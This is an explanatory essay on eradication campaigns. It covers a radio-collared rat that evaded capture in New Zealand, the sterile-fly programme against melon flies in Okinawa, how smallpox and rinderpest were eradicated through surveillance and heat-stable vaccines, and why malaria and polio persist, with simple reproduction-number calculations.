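In 2004 James Russell of the University of Auckland and his colleagues released a rat on a rat-free island and tried to catch it, to test how hard it is to find a single animal. The *Supplementary Methods* to their 2005 paper in *Nature* describe the attempt.

*Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months*, a press release on the news site Scoop, reports that every attempt to detect or catch a radio-collared wild adult male rat failed on Motuhoropapa, a 9.5-hectare island in New Zealand. Once the rat had settled, the researchers set up 15 stations across half a hectare of its home range. Each had a baited snap trap, a wax tag to record tooth marks and an inked tunnel to record footprints. Radio tracking showed that the rat stayed near the stations for eight nights. On the last three nights, the team put five more traps around its den, baited with salmon and salami. They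 later brought in trained dogs.

After ten weeks the researchers lost the radio signal. They then found droppings containing the rat's DNA on Otata, another rat-free island, 400 metres away across open water. Otata had a network of bait stations and tracking tunnels for detecting invaders, but nobody had been maintaining it. The rat remained free for 18 weeks in total. Nature Seychelles' *Rat evades men, dogs and traps* reports that the trap that caught it contained penguin blubber.

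The University of Auckland's *Rodent invasion* concludes that methods for clearing dense populations are unlikely to work on small numbers. One rat is limited evidence for that conclusion, since traps with a 31% chance of catching it each night would still fail eight nights in a row about one time in twenty. But the researchers knew where the rat was from its collar, an advantage most searchers lack. Without it, they might well have concluded that Motuhoropapa was empty, as the team on Henderson Island did after three months without seeing a rat.

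Finding the first new arrival quickly matters as much as finding the last survivor. Norway rats had reinvaded the island group six times between 1981 and 2002. Russell's rat could not breed alone, but a pregnant female at large for 18 weeks could have had daughters old enough to produce litters. In a real invasion in February 2008, staff took several weeks to catch a single rat, according to a later report on Scoop.

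### Melon flies that refused sterile males

The melon fly damages melons, cucumbers and other crops, and Japan used sterile males to remove it from the islands around Okinawa. In a pilot trial on the small island of Kudaka, which had about 10,000 wild flies, Iwahashi (1976) released ten times that number in each of nine weeks. The share of eggs that hatched fell from 56% to 7% in about a month, while in an untreated area on Okinawa it stayed between 46% and 87%. The highest ratio Iwahashi recorded was about eight sterile males per wild male. Random mating at that ratio would reduce hatching to between 5% and 9%, which matches the observed 7%, so the sterile males were competing well with wild males.

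Hibino and Iwahashi later reported resistance to the programme on Okinawa, where some wild females had become unreceptive to sterile males. Iwahashi argues in *Problems Encountered During Long-Term SIT Program in Japan* that continuous releases select for such females. A female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring, so any inherited tendency to avoid sterile males spreads quickly.

If a wild population would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, and a few choosy females accept a wild male ten times as readily as a sterile one, releasing nine sterile males per wild male would halve the number of ordinary females each generation, but the number of choosy females would grow 2.6-fold. With 100 sterile males per wild male, the number of choosy females would also fall, to about 45% of its previous level each generation. Eliminating them would require more than 40 sterile males per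 wild male.

The Okinawa programme reached ratios well above that. *Eradication of the Melon Fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae Coquillett, by Mass Release* (Kakinohana, Kuba and colleagues, 1997) describes how workers first used a male attractant mixed with insecticide to cut wild male numbers to about a twentieth. They then released sterile flies evenly and used traps to find hot spots where wild flies persisted. On the Miyako islands, the ratio of sterile to wild flies in some traps was below one to one at first. Extra releases in the hot spots, and rearing changes that helped the sterile flies fly better, eventually raised it above 100 to one in every trap, and the wild flies disappeared. The same approach cleared the Okinawa group, where traps caught no wild flies after December 1989.

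Kakinohana and colleagues attribute the hot spots to good breeding conditions and weak fliers, and do not mention choosy females. Extra releases would have helped in either case, so we can't tell from the programme's success how common resistance was. Two mating tests give some support to the idea that the wild females had changed, although neither used the females reported to be refusing factory males. Koyama, Nakamori and Kuba (1986), in *Mating Behavior of Wild and Mass-Reared Strains of the Melon Fly*, found that before the main releases on Okinawa began, factory-reared and wild flies mated at random in a field cage. Matsuyama and Kuba (2004), in *Can the Okinawa mass-reared strain of the melon fly, Bactrocera cucurbitae*, found no sign that Okinawa's factory strain and wild flies from Taiwan avoided each other, which suggests that the factory flies had not simply become unattractive.

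A trial on nearby Iheya Island shows that traps can be misleading. Workers tried to remove the males with the attractant alone, and continued until traps baited with the same attractant caught no wild flies. Yet Matsui, Nakamori and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Male Annihilation on a Population of Wild Melon Flies*, found that the proportion of females that had mated did not fall significantly. Either a few males were enough to mate with most of the females, or the remaining males did not respond to the attractant. In the second case, the traps would have missed the surviving males for the same reason the campaign did.

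Japan cleared the last of the islands in 1993. The effort took 22 years and 62.5 billion sterile flies, according to the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), and preventive releases were to continue.

### From small sites to large ones

Small trials can make eradication look too hard because immigrants can reach most of a small site, as on Sanibel. They can also make it look too easy. Clearing Curaçao took fewer than 200,000 sterile flies a week, while the plan for the south-eastern United States called for about 50 million. The US Department of Agriculture's press release on Curaçao, *Successful Eradication Based on New Concept* (1955), described the method as impractical in Texas, where flies would return from Mexico. At Garki, spraying combined with frequent drugs was too expensive to use widely or for long.

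A large area is also more likely to include a place where the method fails, as the difference between Garki and Kisumu illustrates. If a method has a 95% chance of working in each of 100 districts, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works in all of them is less than 1%.

Resistance is especially easy to miss in a small trial. If one female melon fly in a million had been choosy from the start, Kudaka's 10,000 flies would almost certainly have included none, while the Okinawa islands' peak population of about 110 million would have included around 55.

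## Two completed eradications: smallpox and rinderpest

The smallpox and rinderpest campaigns both began with a plan to vaccinate most of the population everywhere. That plan stopped transmission in many countries but failed in others, and the campaigns finished only after their managers switched to finding infections and vaccinating around them. Both finished in and around the Horn of Africa, where wars and nomadic herding made infections hard to find and even harder to reach.

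### A disease anyone could recognise

Smallpox caused a fever and then a rash that left deep scars. Its severe form, variola major, killed between a sixth and a third of the people who caught it, depending on the estimate. When WHO began its intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox still caused 10 to 15 million cases and 1.5 to 2 million deaths a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*.

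The smallpox virus was not exceptionally contagious. In 2001 the British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated its R0 at about 3.5 to 6. Other estimates range from 2 to 20. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* quotes Gani and Leach's explanation that the highest figures come from unusually severe outbreaks and the lowest overlook people who were already immune. The 10 to 12 in the headline is their own estimate for the early part of an outbreak.

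Smallpox had an R0 of 3.5 to 6, which puts the immunity threshold at 71 to 83%. WHO's original target of vaccinating 80% of the population was therefore about right in theory, but many doses did not work and unvaccinated people were unevenly spread.

Smallpox had other features that made it easier to stop than most diseases. An infected person stayed well and could not infect anyone for up to 17 days. A fever and a rash followed, with the rash starting on the face. Patients were usually ill enough to go to bed, so they met few people while infectious. Survivors were immune for life, and one vaccination protected people for at least ten years. No animal or insect carried the virus.

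Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who ran the WHO campaign against smallpox, thought every other candidate disease would be much harder to eradicate. Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, point out that smallpox had no symptomless cases and that health workers could diagnose it without a laboratory. Vaccinators could check their own work because a successful vaccination raised a pustule. It also left a scar, so inspectors could measure coverage by looking at people's arms in a market.

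### A vaccine that survived the heat

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, and WHO's member states agreed but did little for several years. WHO spent about $0.5 million a year, and health services reported only about one case in a hundred, so nobody could tell which countries were making progress. In 1966 the member states approved a budget of $2.4 million a year, with two votes to spare. WHO's director-general expected the campaign to fail, and he reportedly wanted an American in charge so that people would blame the United States rather than WHO (Cohen, 2019, *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*).

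Smallpox vaccine had existed since the 1790s, but liquid vaccine spoiled quickly in tropical heat. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London found a practical way to freeze-dry it in bulk. The dried vaccine remained potent at 37°C for more than a month, so vaccinators could work for weeks without a refrigerator.

Most laboratories had not adopted his method by the time the campaign began. More than 40 were making smallpox vaccine, and when WHO began testing their batches, fewer than 10% of the samples were acceptable. Even if half of all doses had worked, vaccinating 80% of a population would have cut an R0 of 5 only to 3. WHO had experts write a simple production manual, sent consultants to the laboratories, and had two reference laboratories, in Canada and the Netherlands, test the vaccine. According to Cohen, the share of batches that met the standard rose from 31%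 in 1967 to 76% in 1972 and 96% in 1976.

The bifurcated needle was a short steel rod with two prongs that held a drop of vaccine between them. It used a quarter of the usual dose. A thousand needles cost $5, and vaccinators could boil and reuse each one hundreds of times. A villager could learn the technique in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day. More than 95% of the vaccinations took.

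### From mass vaccination to surveillance-containment

In 1969 a survey in Central Java, Indonesia, found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of its 23 million people. The province still had over 1,700 smallpox cases that year, nearly all of them among people the vaccinators had missed. If those people had been scattered at random, each case would have infected an average of only 0.3 others, even with an R0 of 6, so they must have lived close together or mixed mostly with one another.

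India had the same difficulty. Its vaccinators had quotas, which they could fill most easily by revaccinating the same schoolchildren. Some districts reported 90% coverage while outbreaks continued in slums, in remote villages and among travelling labourers. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) suggests another reason why 80% was not enough: R0 may be higher where susceptible people live close together. In 1964 a WHO committee responded to such failures by raising the target to 100%, which hardly anyone thought achievable.

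Surveillance-containment was a way to avoid that target. Every clinic and hospital reported weekly, even if it had seen no smallpox. When one reported a case, a team of two or three people went to the village, isolated the patient, vaccinated everyone nearby, asked about other cases and looked for people the patient had met. Since newly infected people took about two weeks to become infectious, a team that arrived promptly could find them before they passed the virus on. To contain an outbreak of 40 cases in the Indian village of Saiwara in 1968, health workers vaccinated 1,358 people, or 34 for each case, according to a table by Meltzer and colleagues.

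WHO's 1966 plan already included this method, but as a supplement to vaccinating 80% of the population. Starting in late 1966, William Foege, an American doctor and missionary in eastern Nigeria, showed that it could largely replace mass vaccination. Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls that the programme for West and Central Africa had five years to end transmission in 20 countries and changed its strategy after a year and a half. It still ended transmission on time and under budget. He concludes that the campaign began before anyone knew how to eradicate smallpox, and that waiting to find out would have been a mistake.

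Many governments resisted the change. Vaccinations are easy to count and the total always goes up, whereas good surveillance makes things look worse at first because it finds cases that nobody had reported. Some health workers concealed cases because they expected to be punished for them.

### House-to-house searches in India

By September 1973 smallpox remained endemic in five countries, of which India was the largest. Clinics there reported cases, but the reports passed through several layers of offices, each of which delayed and sometimes altered them. A month is about two generations of smallpox transmission, so if a report took a month to arrive and each case infected two others, one case had become seven by the time a team set out.

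From 1973, the campaign in India searched for cases instead of waiting for reports. About 130,000 health workers periodically spent ten days searching whole states, at first visiting every village and later every house. They aimed to reach 90% of houses every two months. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had been reporting none. Containment teams could then reach outbreaks while they were still small, and the searchers found the country's last case little more than 18 months after the first search began.

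In Indonesia, one worker could map smallpox outbreaks across a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of a child with the disease. Henderson and Klepac report that children aged 8 to 12 usually knew of any case within ten kilometres and were happy to talk about it. India offered 100 rupees to anyone who reported a previously unknown outbreak. Teams searched hardest in the season when smallpox was rarest, because stopping one chain of transmission then could prevent many cases later in the year.

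Some of the work was coercive. An epidemiologist quoted by Cohen, who took part in the campaign in Bangladesh, said vaccinators pulled women and children out from under beds and broke down locked doors. This may have stopped some outbreaks, but people who expect such treatment have good reason to hide the next case. It would have worked poorly for a vaccine that required repeated doses.

### Somalia, 1977

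Ethiopia was in a civil war, and its government had at first shown no interest in eradicating smallpox. Near the end of the campaign there, a surveillance agent walked for 15 days to investigate two reported cases that turned out to be chickenpox.

Smallpox then reappeared in Somalia, which had apparently been free of it for 14 years. The first patients developed a rash in August and September 1976. Somali teams suspected that travellers had brought the virus from Ethiopia, but never established the source. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* (Khan, Williams and colleagues, 2026) transcribes the handwritten case lists, which record 3,255 cases. The number of field staff rose from 381 in March 1977 to 3,301 in June. Once a laboratory had confirmed the first case of an outbreak, the person who reported it and the health worker who verified it each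 received 200 shillings. The reward worked less well among nomads, who had often moved on.

These outbreaks were almost certainly variola minor, a mild form of smallpox that killed about 1% of patients. Because it was mild, governments in parts of Africa where it was common saw little reason throughout the campaign to spend money on fighting it. The mildness hindered searchers less, since variola minor still produced a rash.

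The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. Teams searched for two more years before WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979. Endemic countries paid about two-thirds of that, which Henderson argued was little more than they had already been spending on control. The United States spent $92.8 million on smallpox vaccination in 1968, even though it had no smallpox, and nine Americans died that year from complications of the vaccine.

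### How much of the credit belongs to containment

Accounts of the campaign often present surveillance-containment as the idea that made eradication possible. Henderson thought the heat-stable vaccine was even more important, and he noted that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up surveillance-containment. *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, a tribute to him, is closer to Foege's view and calls surveillance-containment vastly better than indiscriminate mass vaccination.

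Credit is hard to divide between the two methods because their effects multiply. If a share p of people are immune and containment prevents a share c of the infections that would otherwise still occur, R is roughly R0 × (1 − p) × (1 − c). With an R0 of 5, containment must prevent more than 80% of infections if nobody is immune, more than 60% if half the population is immune, and more than a third if 70% are immune. The containment teams in India worked in a country that had been vaccinating people for years, and they might have failed in a population with no immunity.

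The evidence from West Africa is ambiguous for a similar reason. The Center for Global Development credits quick detection and containment for the fact that 17 of the region's 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years. But if the programme changed its strategy after a year and a half, as Foege says, mass vaccination had been under way for most of those two years.

The best evidence for containment comes from places such as Central Java and India, where smallpox persisted even though mass vaccination had reached most people. Even there, nobody left comparable districts unsearched as a control, the way the Garki researchers left some villages unsprayed. India also received more money, more staff and better vaccine at about the same time as the searches began. Containment was probably necessary to eliminate smallpox in South Asia, but probably not in parts of East Africa.

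Henderson also gave luck a good deal of credit. Cohen quotes him as saying, "Had the effort begun a year earlier or later, it might have failed". In the West African programme's first four years, its 18 countries had 23 changes of government between them. Refugees from the war that created Bangladesh carried smallpox back into that country after it had been cleared. Henderson thought that any of several such obstacles could have stopped the campaign, and that an unexpected event or a special effort overcame each one.

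### How the first African campaign against rinderpest lost its gains

A relative of the measles virus caused rinderpest, or cattle plague. The disease could kill 90% of a herd within days, and outbreaks led to famine among people who depended on cattle. Half a century before the disease disappeared, the British vet Walter Plowright, working in Kenya, developed a safe vaccine that gave cattle lifelong immunity.

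From 1962 to 1976, African governments and foreign donors ran a rinderpest vaccination campaign called Joint Project 15 (JP15). Teams worked through the affected part of the continent one region at a time, trying to vaccinate every cattle herd. The campaign nearly succeeded. Rossiter, Jessett and colleagues (1983) write in *Re-emergence of rinderpest as a threat in East Africa since 1979* that East Africa was virtually free of the disease after the mid-1960s and that people considered it beaten.

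But JP15 had missed a few places where the virus persisted, including one in Sudan and another among the nomadic herds of Mali and Mauritania. Vaccination elsewhere kept the virus from spreading far until governments ran short of money and vaccinated fewer cattle. Vets diagnosed rinderpest in north-eastern Uganda in 1979. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the virus spread in the 1980s from Sudan across Central Africa to Nigeria, where it met virus spreading east from Mali and Mauritania. The epidemic killed cattle across much of sub-Saharan Africa.

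It took both the missed herds and the fall in vaccination to cause this. Governments could have stopped vaccinating safely if JP15 had cleared the last few places. If they had kept vaccinating at the same rate, the virus would have stayed where it was, but they would have had to keep paying indefinitely. JP15 had in effect only controlled the disease, but its managers acted as if they had eliminated it.

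Vaccinating too few cattle can also make the disease harder to find. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* cites a proposal that inadequate coverage could for this reason be worse than no vaccination. Suppose that rinderpest has an R0 of 4 and enters a herd of 100 cattle. In a standard epidemic model, if none are immune, it infects about 98, which no herder could miss. If 70 are immune, R is 1.2, and the virus infects only about nine. It can still pass from herd to herd, but a herder could mistake nine sick animals for cases of another disease. India's mass vaccination reached only 40 to 50% of its cattle, which was low enough to allow outbreaks of this kind.

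### Finding the last infected herds

Rinderpest survived longest in the grazing lands of the Greater Horn of Africa. *Rinderpest Eradication* (Mariner, House and colleagues, 2012) describes the region as having weak governance, poor security and little infrastructure. Plowright's vaccine needed refrigeration, but the herds moved with the seasons and were often days from the nearest refrigerator.

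Jeffrey Mariner, an American vet, helped to solve the first problem in 1990 with a version of the vaccine that lasted eight months at 37°C, or 30 days in the field without refrigeration, so vaccinators could travel on foot. *New analysis in ‘Science’ tells how world eradicated deadliest cattle plague*, from the International Livestock Research Institute (ILRI) in Nairobi, describes how Mariner and his colleagues trained local herders as community animal health workers, who walked from herd to herd. These workers vaccinated cattle at least as well as vets did, and often made more than 80% of the cattle in an area immune within a short time.

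Herders were even more useful as a source of information. Their living depended on noticing sick cattle, and they knew the early signs of rinderpest, which herds had it and where those herds would go next. Vets began to interview them systematically, a method known as participatory surveillance, and found outbreaks that official reporting had missed. In 2000, Tom Olaka, a community animal health worker, reported the last outbreak in the borderlands of Uganda, Sudan and Kenya.

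Good information let the rinderpest campaign stop relying on mass vaccination. Annual mass vaccination had worked in most countries but not in Ethiopia, Uganda or Sudan, where herds moved and governments had little money. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination*, which reviews the rinderpest campaign for lessons about rabies, says that these countries eliminated the disease within a few years of concentrating on communities known to be infected. This also protected countries that had already eliminated rinderpest, because the disease had kept returning from these three.

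India followed a similar sequence. It vaccinated cattle nationwide, then stopped vaccinating zone by zone, except along state borders. Without vaccination, any remaining infection would cause an outbreak large enough to notice. By January 1994 India recognised rinderpest in only three southern states, where Operation Village Search looked for the remaining pockets. According to FAO, progress sped up when vets realised that many supposed rinderpest outbreaks were almost certainly peste des petits ruminants (PPR), a related disease of sheep and goats.

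Rinderpest lacked two features that made smallpox easier to eradicate. Some strains made cattle only mildly ill, so the virus could circulate without the deaths that usually revealed it. It also infected wild animals. Roeder, Mariner and Kock (2013), in *Rinderpest*, list both among the difficulties the campaign had to overcome in its last stage. Wild animals were evidently not a permanent reservoir for rinderpest in the way that monkeys are for yellow fever, because the disease disappeared from wildlife after the campaign had cleared it from cattle.

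WGBH's *How African Cattle Herders Wiped Out an Ancient Plague* (2012) reports that the campaign's architects consider the key innovation social rather than technological. However, Rinaldi's *Tackling animal diseases to protect human health* (2013) quotes a passage in which Mariner and his colleagues give the heat-stable vaccine equal credit. The two would be hard to separate, since herders could not have carried a vaccine that needed a refrigerator. Mariner invented the vaccine and helped to develop the programme with the herders, so he is well informed but not neutral. The failure of earlier mass vaccination in the same countries supports his account, although a better vaccine and better targeting arrived at about the same time.

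Vets confirmed the last outbreak in 2001. Ten years later FAO and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared the world free of rinderpest.

### Virus in freezers

In 1978, within a year of the last natural case of smallpox, a laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, caused a small outbreak and one death. Governments later consolidated the known stocks of the virus, which HealthDay's *Predicting a Potential Terrorist Threat* lists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a facility in Novosibirsk, Russia. Undeclared stocks may also exist, and no search could rule them out, because a sealed vial in a freezer causes no infections that would reveal it.

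Rinderpest virus was kept in far more places. After the 2011 declaration, Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues surveyed 150 countries and found that 44 laboratories in 35 countries still held the virus (*Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era*, 2013). Some of it was weakened vaccine virus, but some laboratories had field strains. By 2021, the number of institutions known to hold rinderpest material had fallen to 14 (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, 2022).

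The risk of a release rises with the number of sites. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing live virus, the chance of at least one release in ten years would be 36% with 44 sites, 13% with 14 and 2% with two. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustration, and nobody knows the real one.

A release would also be harder to contain with each decade, because once vaccination stops, the population gradually becomes as susceptible as it was before the campaign. In 1978 most British adults had probably been vaccinated against smallpox. Few people under 50 have been now, and the cattle alive today have never encountered rinderpest or its vaccine. A government that relies on eradication therefore has to keep some vaccine in reserve and retain some people who can recognise the disease.

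### What two successes can show

| | Smallpox | Rinderpest |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of infection | Distinctive rash; very few silent infections | Usually severe, but some strains mild |
| Hosts | Humans only | Cattle, buffalo and wild hoofed animals |
| Protection from vaccine | At least ten years | Lifelong |
| Heat-stable vaccine | 1950s | 1990 |
| Where mass vaccination fell short | India, Central Java | Sudan, Ethiopia, Uganda |
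| Who found the hidden cases | House-to-house searchers, schoolchildren, paid informants | Herders, community animal health workers |

The smallpox and rinderpest campaigns each had a cheap vaccine that gave long protection and that vaccinators could eventually carry without refrigeration. Ordinary people could see most infections of either disease, and both campaigns learned to ask them where the disease was. Both concentrated on the last infected places and had international backing for decades.

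Two successes can show that a condition is not necessary for eradication. Rinderpest, for example, was eradicated even though it had wild hosts and mild strains. But two successes are not enough to tell whether a feature that both campaigns shared was decisive, helpful or irrelevant. That would require comparing them with campaigns that lacked one shared feature but had the others, or that had all of them and failed.

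Measles comes close to being such a case. It produces a rash, has no animal reservoir, and is caused by a relative of the rinderpest virus. Its vaccine gives long protection, yet it still circulates. The obvious difference from smallpox is that measles spreads much more easily, so a far larger share of people must be immune to stop it. That would suggest that a modest R0 mattered more to the smallpox campaign than it appears to in most accounts. But governments have never mounted a comparable worldwide campaign against measles, so perhaps they could have eradicated it had they tried.

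## Two unfinished campaigns: malaria and polio

Health agencies have spent far more trying to eradicate malaria and polio than they spent on smallpox, and both diseases are still spreading. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. Wild polio paralysed only 52 people in 2025, but cases in Afghanistan doubled in 2026.

### The global malaria programme, 1955 to 1969

WHO's member states approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955, largely because of the insecticide DDT. The mosquitoes that carry malaria often rest on walls after feeding, and since the 1930s health workers had killed them there with pyrethrum, a plant extract that they had to spray every week. DDT stayed lethal for six months to a year, so spray teams could cover large rural areas.

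Killing adult mosquitoes reduces malaria more than it reduces mosquito numbers. The parasite must develop inside a mosquito for roughly 12 days before the insect can pass it on. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 28% live that long. If spraying lowers daily survival to 70%, only 1.4% do. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that Macdonald's model of malaria drew attention to this effect and strengthened the case for a worldwide campaign.

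The plan had four phases. Surveyors first mapped the malarious areas. In the attack phase, teams sprayed every house for four or five years, while most existing infections died out. In the consolidation phase, planned to last three years, spraying stopped and health workers searched for remaining cases. Ordinary health services then took over and watched for imported cases.

Campaign managers wanted to know exactly when to stop spraying. WHO's experts eventually gave a figure of fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year, which they later tightened to 0.1. They told managers to use local judgement as well, but managers treated the figures as thresholds. In a country of ten million people, even the stricter figure allowed almost 1,000 known cases in the year spraying ended. The country then depended on surveillance to find any remaining cases, and Nájera and colleagues say nobody in the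 mid-1950s had a clear idea how to organise surveillance that could detect the last ones.

The programme did best in places that already had good malaria control. By 1973 WHO had certified Spain, Italy, the United States, Cuba, Taiwan and more than a dozen other countries and territories as free of malaria. *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands or relatively rich ones. *A sticky situation* points out that economic development was also reducing malaria at the time, so spraying may not account for the whole decline.

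Most of tropical Africa was never part of the programme. Delegates objected in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria there, and many areas lacked the roads and health services that repeated spraying required. In the 1960s WHO started a "pre-eradication programme", mainly in Africa, to build up health services, but it had no model of the minimum services a country would need.

The programme also had trouble adapting. Its planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to, and they discouraged local variations. International money went only to countries that adopted the standard plan. Many countries stopped draining marshes and using other older methods. The United States, which had paid more than 85% of the contributions to WHO's special malaria account, stopped contributing in 1963.

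Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria specialists, but its surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening figures, and a major epidemic followed in 1968–69. In 1969 WHO's member states kept eradication as the ultimate goal but accepted control as the practical aim wherever eradication was not yet feasible.

### What a reproduction number of 115 means

Smith, McKenzie and colleagues (2007), in *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria*, estimated R0 for 121 African populations from the number of infectious bites a person receives each year and the share of people carrying the parasite, both of which field surveys measure. The estimates range from about 1 to more than 3,000, with a median of 115. Half lie between 30 and 815.

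The last column of the table below shows what would remain if spraying cut transmission by 90%, about as much as it did at Garki.

| R0 | Reduction needed to bring R to 1 | R after a 90% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 30 (lower quartile) | 96.7% | 3 |
| 115 (median) | 99.1% | 11.5 |
| 815 (upper quartile) | 99.9% | 81.5 |
| 3,000 | 99.97% | 300 |

Spraying that cuts transmission by 90% would eliminate malaria where R0 is below 10, but it would fail in at least three-quarters of the African populations in the study. Adding a second measure that independently removes another 90% would bring R to about 1.2 at the median site, but R must fall below 1 to eliminate malaria. In Smith and colleagues' simulations, treated bed nets and indoor spraying in every household also could not stop transmission at R0 values well below the median.

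These estimates are very uncertain. When Smith and colleagues corrected for immunity and for biases in who gets tested, the range widened to between less than 1 and nearly 11,000, although the median fell only to 86. A bigger problem is that different methods can give very different results. In Madang, Papua New Guinea, their method implies an R0 above 500, but an estimate based on the ages at which people acquire antibodies gave about 7. A campaign would have to cut transmission by 99.8% if the first figure is right, but by 86% if the second is. The two may differ because malaria consists of many strains, each of which spreads much less easily than malaria as a whole, but this remains unresolved.

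A high R0 also does not mean that malaria spreads quickly, because one generation takes more than 200 days. In that time, influenza with an R0 of 2 and a generation time of ten days could double 20 times and produce a million cases. According to *Receptivity to malaria*, very high R0 values occur where few people receive treatment, because an untreated person can keep infecting mosquitoes for months. Prompt treatment should therefore lower R considerably, as long as infected people without symptoms receive it too.

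Mosquitoes also bite some people much more than others. Smith and colleagues simulated small communities in which 20% of people received 80% of the bites. Protecting people at random would require 98% coverage at an R0 of 50 and 99.95% at an R0 of 2,000. If health workers could protect exactly the people bitten most, they would need to cover only about 20% and 50% of people at those R0 values. But they would first have to identify those people, and the reasons some people are bitten more range from body odour to the distance between a house and the nearest breeding site.

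Some simple models suggest that malaria could persist even after a campaign pushes R0 below 1. Griffin (2016), in *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, tested two more detailed models and found no such effect with the best-fitting parameter values. In both, malaria disappears if R0 stays below 1 for long enough. An R0 below 1 is therefore the right target, but much of Africa is very far from it.

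### Resistance, and parasites that tests cannot detect

Mosquitoes resistant to DDT appeared in Greece in 1951, four years before the global programme began. Supporters of eradication argued for haste because DDT, the best tool available, might soon stop working. Doctors confirmed in 1960 that some malaria parasites resisted the drug chloroquine, but campaign managers still expected spraying to stop transmission and took little notice. By the mid-1960s there was evidence that mosquitoes in southern Mexico were avoiding the insecticide.

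Both kinds of resistance are now widespread. *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026), an article by the Nigerian investigative news outlet ICIR, summarises WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025*. Mosquitoes resist pyrethroids, the insecticides commonly used on bed nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that reported data. Four African countries have confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria treatments. TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says* covers the same report but gives the number of countries as eight or more, perhaps because it includes suspected resistance.

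Malaria parasites have also evolved in a way that makes them harder to detect. The most common rapid test detects HRP2, a protein that *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for this protein, *pfhrp2*, and survive without it, so the test is often negative. If a nurse trusts that result, the patient goes home untreated, and mosquitoes can keep picking up the parasite.

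Suppose a district has 1,000 ordinary infections and one with the deletion. Testing and treatment hold R at 0.8 for ordinary parasites, but R is 1.6 for parasites the test misses. After ten generations there are about 107 ordinary infections and 110 undetectable ones. Clinics would report an 89% fall in malaria, and their figures would keep falling, although the true total had already begun to rise.

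Managers could count the resistant insects described earlier and see their numbers rising again, but this mutation both protects the parasite and hides it from the count. Health services can switch to tests for a different protein, as Eritrea did in 2016 after hospitals found many patients with false negative results. But someone has to examine blood under a microscope or run genetic tests to notice that the first test is failing. Testing and treatment may not be the only reason these parasites spread, since they were already common in the Peruvian Amazon before clinics there relied on rapid tests.

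### When malaria programmes weakened

In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) searched the literature for places where malaria had risen again after a control programme had suppressed it. They found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Published accounts attributed 91% of these at least partly to a weakened programme, 59% to conditions that had become more favourable to malaria, and 32% to resistance or other technical problems. The categories overlap because many accounts give several causes.

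Malaria programmes most often weakened because they lacked money. In India, cases fell from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. American supplies of DDT then ended, India could not replace all of them, and cases climbed to six million by 1976. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying with foreign support reduced the share of people infected to between 0.5% and 2%. The local government then took over the cost, which equalled the district's whole health budget. It stopped spraying, and malaria had risen sharply by 1959.

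Success sometimes caused the cuts. Donors phased out aid to Thailand in 1970 because only 1.7% of blood samples were testing positive for malaria. Six years later, 8% were. Swaziland cut its malaria staff from 36 to seven once people no longer saw the disease as a problem, and epidemics followed.

The 91% figure probably exaggerates how much programmes matter compared with biology. Cohen and colleagues counted a resurgence only where a programme had first suppressed malaria, which leaves out places where malaria was too intense to suppress. They also did not look for programmes that had weakened without a resurgence. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes rested on detailed analysis, and of those, 27 concerned weak programmes and three concerned technical problems.

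Uganda provides better evidence of cause and effect. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes how malaria quickly returned there after a spraying programme ended, then fell again once spraying resumed. A change in the weather or in resistance is unlikely to have matched both dates. But malaria is less likely to rebound after control stops where better housing, drainage or health care has permanently lowered R0. That may explain why countries that have eliminated malaria have usually stayed free of it, a pattern that *A sticky situation* examines.

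WHO's 2025 report estimates 282 million malaria cases in 2024, nine million more than in 2023. Deaths rose from 598,000 to 610,000, about 95% of them in WHO's African region. Funding was $3.9 billion, less than half the target. But the number of countries with endemic malaria fell from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024, and WHO has certified 47 countries as malaria-free. Countries on the edge of malaria's range are eliminating it, while those with the most malaria are making little progress.

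### Why polio is hard to find

In 1988, when polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, WHO's member states resolved to eradicate it by 2000. Polio resembles smallpox in some ways. It has no animal reservoir, its vaccines are cheap, and its R0 is usually estimated at about 5 to 7, so immunity in 80 to 86% of people should be enough to stop it.

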